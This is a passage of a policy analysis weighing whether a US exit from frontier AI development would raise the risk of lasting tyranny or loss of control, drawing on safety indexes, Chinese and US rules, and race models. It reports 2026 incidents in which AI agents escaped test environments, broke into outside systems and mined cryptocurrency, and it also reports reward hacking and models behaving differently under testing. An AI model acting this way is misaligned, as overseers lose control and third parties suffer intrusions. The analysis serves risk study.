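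A tyranny entrenched by AI might never end. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), classes a dystopia from which humanity can never recover as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Past dictatorships ended because their people or rivals overthrew them, or because the dictator died. A regime with obedient AI, no foreign competitor and an ideology that never died out might not end in any of these ways.

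Much of the disagreement is about duration. Suppose that dominance destroys a share b of the value of human life while it lasts, and that it lasts for a share d of humanity's future. The weight w is then roughly

w = bd.

If b is 0.5 and the tyranny takes up 1% of the future, w is 0.005. A certainty of Chinese dominance would then be as bad as a half-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. If the tyranny is permanent, w is 0.5, and a certainty of Chinese dominance would be as bad as a 50-percentage-point rise. If life under the regime were worse than not existing at all, b would be above 1, and permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction.

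Estimates of the chance of a lasting tyranny vary enormously. Caplan, quoted by Econlib (2008), put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last a thousand or more at 5%. Clare's rough calculation for AI assumes a 10% chance that some AI gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that the regime then makes its rule perpetual, which multiply to about one in 30,000. The estimates differ partly because lasting a thousand years is much easier than lasting forever, and otherwise because they rely on guesswork.

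A US withdrawal would mainly change the middle step of Clare's calculation. If China alone built the decisive AI, and its government counts as totalitarian, the 3% would become nearly 100%. The result would rise about thirtyfold, to a still small one in 1,000 or so. The 1% is the most doubtful of the three figures. If Finnveden and colleagues are right that AI would make lock-in technically possible, a regime that already dominated the world and had its AI under control might have far more than a 1% chance of achieving it.

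It is also unclear how harshly a secure regime would rule. It would have less to fear from its subjects and might leave them alone, as the Party today interferes less in most people's daily lives than it did under Mao. But it would also need their work and goodwill less, and that need has given even dictators a reason to keep people fed and educated. A regime that no longer depended on its people might treat them well for generations and then stop, and they would have no way to object.

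Caplan's warning also applies to people who want a joint halt. He thinks a world government would be the most dangerous step towards lasting totalitarianism, because it would leave no freer country to learn from or escape to, and he fears that exaggerated alarm about other disasters could lead to one. Countries that set up an agency with the power to inspect every data centre and punish every violator would have to make sure that nobody could turn it into a world government.

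## Would loss of control be more likely if the United States stopped?

After an American withdrawal, the most capable AI would come from Chinese laboratories and perhaps a few in other countries. With fewer rivals, they would be under less pressure to hurry, but they would also have less outside help in making their systems controllable. Whether L, the probability of loss of control, rose or fell would depend on how careful these developers are, how that would change without American competition, and how much alignment research would survive. There is a fair amount of evidence about how careful they are today, but very little about the other two factors.

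### How careful the remaining developers are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad comparison and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table omits the grades for governance and information sharing.

| Company | Owner's country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety |
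|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

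If the five American-owned companies stopped, the highest score among the remaining companies would be 0.88, a third of Anthropic's. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, the document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Zhipu promised one when it signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies left existential safety to their government, and called this "complete passivity".

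Nationality explains only part of the pattern. xAI scores below two of the Chinese companies, and Mistral comes last even though European rules on AI are among the strictest. Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The index rewards openness as well as safety. Ten of its 37 indicators concern sharing information, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer it. A company that tested its models carefully and told nobody would get a poor grade. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), which the institute published with the previous edition, attributes the gap between the top three companies and the others partly to limited disclosure. Moonshot and ByteDance, which would be among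 the leaders after an American exit, are not in the index.

The last column matters most for superintelligence, because it covers plans and research for keeping control of very capable systems. No company did better than D+. If controlling a superintelligence takes far more than anyone is doing now, the difference between a D+ and an F may hardly affect the outcome. Barnett and Scher's ratings reflect the same view, with a high risk of losing control under both a US government project and lightly regulated private companies.

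Tests of the models themselves depend less on what companies choose to publish. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open models from China's Zhipu and Moonshot and from America's Nvidia were among the worst. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%. On this measure, the differences between American companies are as striking as any difference between the countries. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

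A September 2025 comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was less favourable to China. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions from a hijacker. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre belongs to a government that promotes American AI, and both countries' models have changed since. These tests mainly show how easily outsiders can misuse a model, not whether it would escape its makers' control.

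### What governments require

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess and register the chatbots they offer to the public. Under technical requirements that became a national standard in November 2025, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks on the official list concern content, such as threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. This may be why Zhipu and Alibaba do better than Meta on current harms but fail on existential safety. The rules also show that the Chinese government can make its whole industry test models before release when it cares about the result.

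A Chinese government framework from September 2025 names loss of control as a danger, but it is non-binding guidance. The most detailed Chinese treatment is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, for dangers that include self-replication, scheming against developers and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory then tested recent models from its own researchers and from other developers. None crossed a red line. Most stayed below the yellow lines for self-replication and scheming, but some reasoning models did not.

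That is more than self-description, since the laboratory also tested other developers' models, but it chose both the thresholds and the tests. The framework does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and most of the evidence about those companies comes from their own statements. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models and maintain safety teams. Concordia AI found that the number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, but this doesn't show how much of the research reaches the models that companies sell.

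Spending on alignment would be a better measure, but neither country's companies publish figures that outsiders can compare. The best-known American figure is a pledge OpenAI made in 2023 to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a report that OpenAI broke the pledge. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

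American rules are patchier than Chinese ones but address loss of control more directly. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The federal government has intervened case by case. For example, it had OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while the government assessed what the model could do, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Mandatory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protections are still only proposals, although Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that both could win large majorities after November's elections.

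Outside evaluators now have some access to both Anthropic and OpenAI, though Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes only "at least some form" of embedding at OpenAI. After a US withdrawal, these evaluators would have no frontier developers to evaluate unless Chinese laboratories let them in. Beijing may prefer its own institutions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026), from a Brookings dialogue, describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Participants in the dialogue generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes.

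### The incidents of 2026

The companies with the best grades also had the most alarming incidents of the year. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Parrack recounts that over the same summer, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, downloaded US census data with access keys they had found online, and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal and an Australian parks app. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. OpenAI paused training and later shelved a release.

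These were small losses of control. The agents did things their developers had not intended, outside the environments meant to contain them, and nobody stopped them in time. Anyone who thinks American laboratories can be trusted with much stronger systems has to explain why they failed to control these.

The public record is also unusually full. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR investigated it independently. A less open company might have said nothing, and one with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the attack. Some of the incidents would have become public anyway, because the victim of a break-in can report it, but a company can much more easily hide an agent that cheats during training.

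China has at least one similar case. In a paper published at the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that during training an agent called ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency, without anyone telling it to. The reviewers who assessed Alibaba for the index credited the company with disclosing more than other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to misbehave. One published case does not show how common such behaviour is in Chinese laboratories.

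A fair comparison of American and Chinese safety practice would need the number of incidents per hour that agents run, but no company publishes both its incident count and its agents' running hours. It would also have to account for ability, since a weaker agent may try to break out and fail. Chinese models are about half a year behind, so their developers may meet the same problems in 2027, with American reports to learn from. On present evidence, the incidents count against American safety practice, but they do not show whether Chinese practice is better or worse.

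Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to obtain a reward. Gray Swan tries to measure this tendency, and OpenAI's newest model now has the lowest rate of it. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem. But frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a low score may not reflect how a model acts in ordinary use.

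### Less pressure, and fewer laboratories

If the United States stopped, the remaining developers could be in less of a hurry. The best direct evidence that competition weakens caution comes from American companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a dangerous threshold, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

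That is a change in written policy. Nobody has measured how much it raised the chance of an accident, and the link is only an assumption in the formal race models. The pressure also came largely from other American companies. A withdrawal would remove those companies and the pressure on them, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu would still compete with one another for customers. Beijing could order them all to slow down, as it ordered them all to filter content, but so far it has not tried to slow them for safety reasons.

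There would also be fewer laboratories in which something could go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that nine developers reach a dangerous level of capability, that each of five American ones has a 2% chance of losing control there, and that each of four others has a 5% chance. If the accidents are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.26.

Without the American developers, the chance that at least one developer loses control falls to about 19%, even though the Americans were the more careful ones. That reduction disappears if their absence raises the risk at each of the four remaining developers from 5% to about 7.4%.

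The assumption of independence is doubtful because all these companies train their models in much the same way. If the method fails for one, it may fail for all, and removing five of the nine would then change little. Rendall and colleagues also mention the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when several developers each judge whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides the outcome. If that developer is Chinese or French, an American exit would not remove it.

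### Who would use the extra time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing undermines the safety research meant to make a race survivable. They begin with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a capability frontier (the most capable system it has built) and a safety range (the most capable system it could build safely). Technical research extends the safety range, and tests show how close the frontier is to the limit of that range. But the tests are useful only if the developer can stop when they give a bad result. A country that races gives up much of its ability to stop, so a good part of its safety research loses its purpose.

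Their second point is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and to use it as a research assistant, before something more dangerous replaces it. They therefore know less at every level of capability. Companies in a hurry are also likely to assign more of their staff and AI systems to capabilities, and fewer to safety.

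Some of the defences are political rather than technical, and better models cannot speed them up much. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and governments need time to agree on measures that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war. Alignment alone would not remove every danger either, since people could still misuse an obedient system or gradually hand so much power to AI that they could not take it back. All of this is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but most of it is hard to dispute.

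Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is against racing, so it only partly supports withdrawal. They illustrate it with payoffs like those in RAND's prisoner's dilemma, but halve the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the dangers. A country whose rival is certain to race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They say they are unsure what that country should do, partly because extinction may be much worse than these payoffs reflect. They put more weight on a country's power to influence whether its rival races. China might also go on building without racing, which these payoffs do not cover.

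They set out the best reply themselves, which is that alignment research may depend on frontier AI. Results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, so researchers need the newest systems to study. They may also need those systems to do some of the research, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both plan to rely on AI for part of the safety work. If safety knowledge advances only as fast as the frontier, slowing the frontier gains little. Closing American laboratories could also greatly slow safety research if most of the people who do it work there.

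Both sides can be put in one expression. Let v, as before, be China's pace on its own as a fraction of the present American pace, and let a be the fraction of useful safety research that continues after an American exit. The amount of research done while AI passes through each level of capability then changes by a factor of

a/v.

If China advanced at half the old pace, the world would be better prepared at each level of AI capability as long as more than half the research survived, but at the full pace any loss of research would leave it worse prepared. In either case, the world would have some extra time to prepare at the start, because the frontier would not advance until China caught up with the last American models. Laws and treaties would benefit from a slower pace however much research survived.

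Nobody has measured a, but it would not be zero. Academics already do much of their work on open models, including Chinese ones, because they can examine and alter the models' internals. Researchers who left OpenAI or Anthropic could do the same as long as Chinese companies kept publishing weights. But they would lose access to unreleased models, to the training process, and to records of what went wrong during it. They could find out whether a finished model cheats, but would have difficulty finding out how it learned to. The incidents of 2026 were discovered inside companies or in tests that companies ran.

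The research also has to reach the developers who need it. American researchers can publish a safety method, but they can't make DeepSeek adopt it, and a method developed on last year's models may not work on this year's. Chinese companies can now copy American safety techniques. After a US withdrawal, they would have to develop more of their own, and their grades for existential safety give little reason to expect that they would do so quickly.

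### Models that nobody can recall

Chinese laboratories release many of their best models with open weights. A developer that loses confidence in a model after publishing its weights cannot cancel the release the way OpenAI could, so some mistakes become permanent.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own service, which OpenAI can monitor or close, but nobody can stop people from further training a model they have already downloaded. The ease of removing safeguards is one of the few mechanisms here that researchers have measured, but it mainly affects misuse. An open model raises the risk of losing control if it can resist correction, because no single owner could shut down every copy and somebody might remove its restraints on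 purpose.

Nvidia, an American company, also releases open models, and they did badly in Gray Swan's tests too. One of them followed hidden malicious instructions in 94.3% of cases. Chinese companies might also close their models once they led. As long as those models stayed open, the United States would need defences against systems it had not built. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends preparing for dangerous AI by strengthening networks and countermeasures instead of trying to win a race or limit progress. The strategy is also meant to avoid disrupting American progress in AI. If the United States gave up frontier work, it would have weaker models for finding its own vulnerabilities.

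### Stored-up compute

Critics of a pause often warn that chips would accumulate while frontier training was stopped, and that progress would jump when it resumed. A jump is dangerous because developers would skip intermediate systems they might have learned from. No one has observed such a jump after a pause in AI, because no major developer has paused for long enough.

If the stock of chips doubled every year, a laboratory that returned after a three-year pause could use eight times as many. The Institute for Progress counts each doubling as worth 3.25 months of progress, so the laboratory would advance by roughly ten months at once. The pause would still have delayed progress by more than two years overall. Better methods discovered during the pause would make the jump larger, while lower demand would make it smaller because factories would make fewer chips. Using the chips to serve customers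 during the pause would not reduce the jump much, because companies could switch them back to training.

This danger is greater with a pause or a joint halt than with a US withdrawal. If China continued, it would use its chips as it got them, so its frontier would advance gradually. The American stock of chips would matter if the United States sold it or resumed development. A government that had closed its laboratories and then saw China approaching superintelligence might restart them in a panic, with far more chips than before but few of the people who knew how to test their systems.
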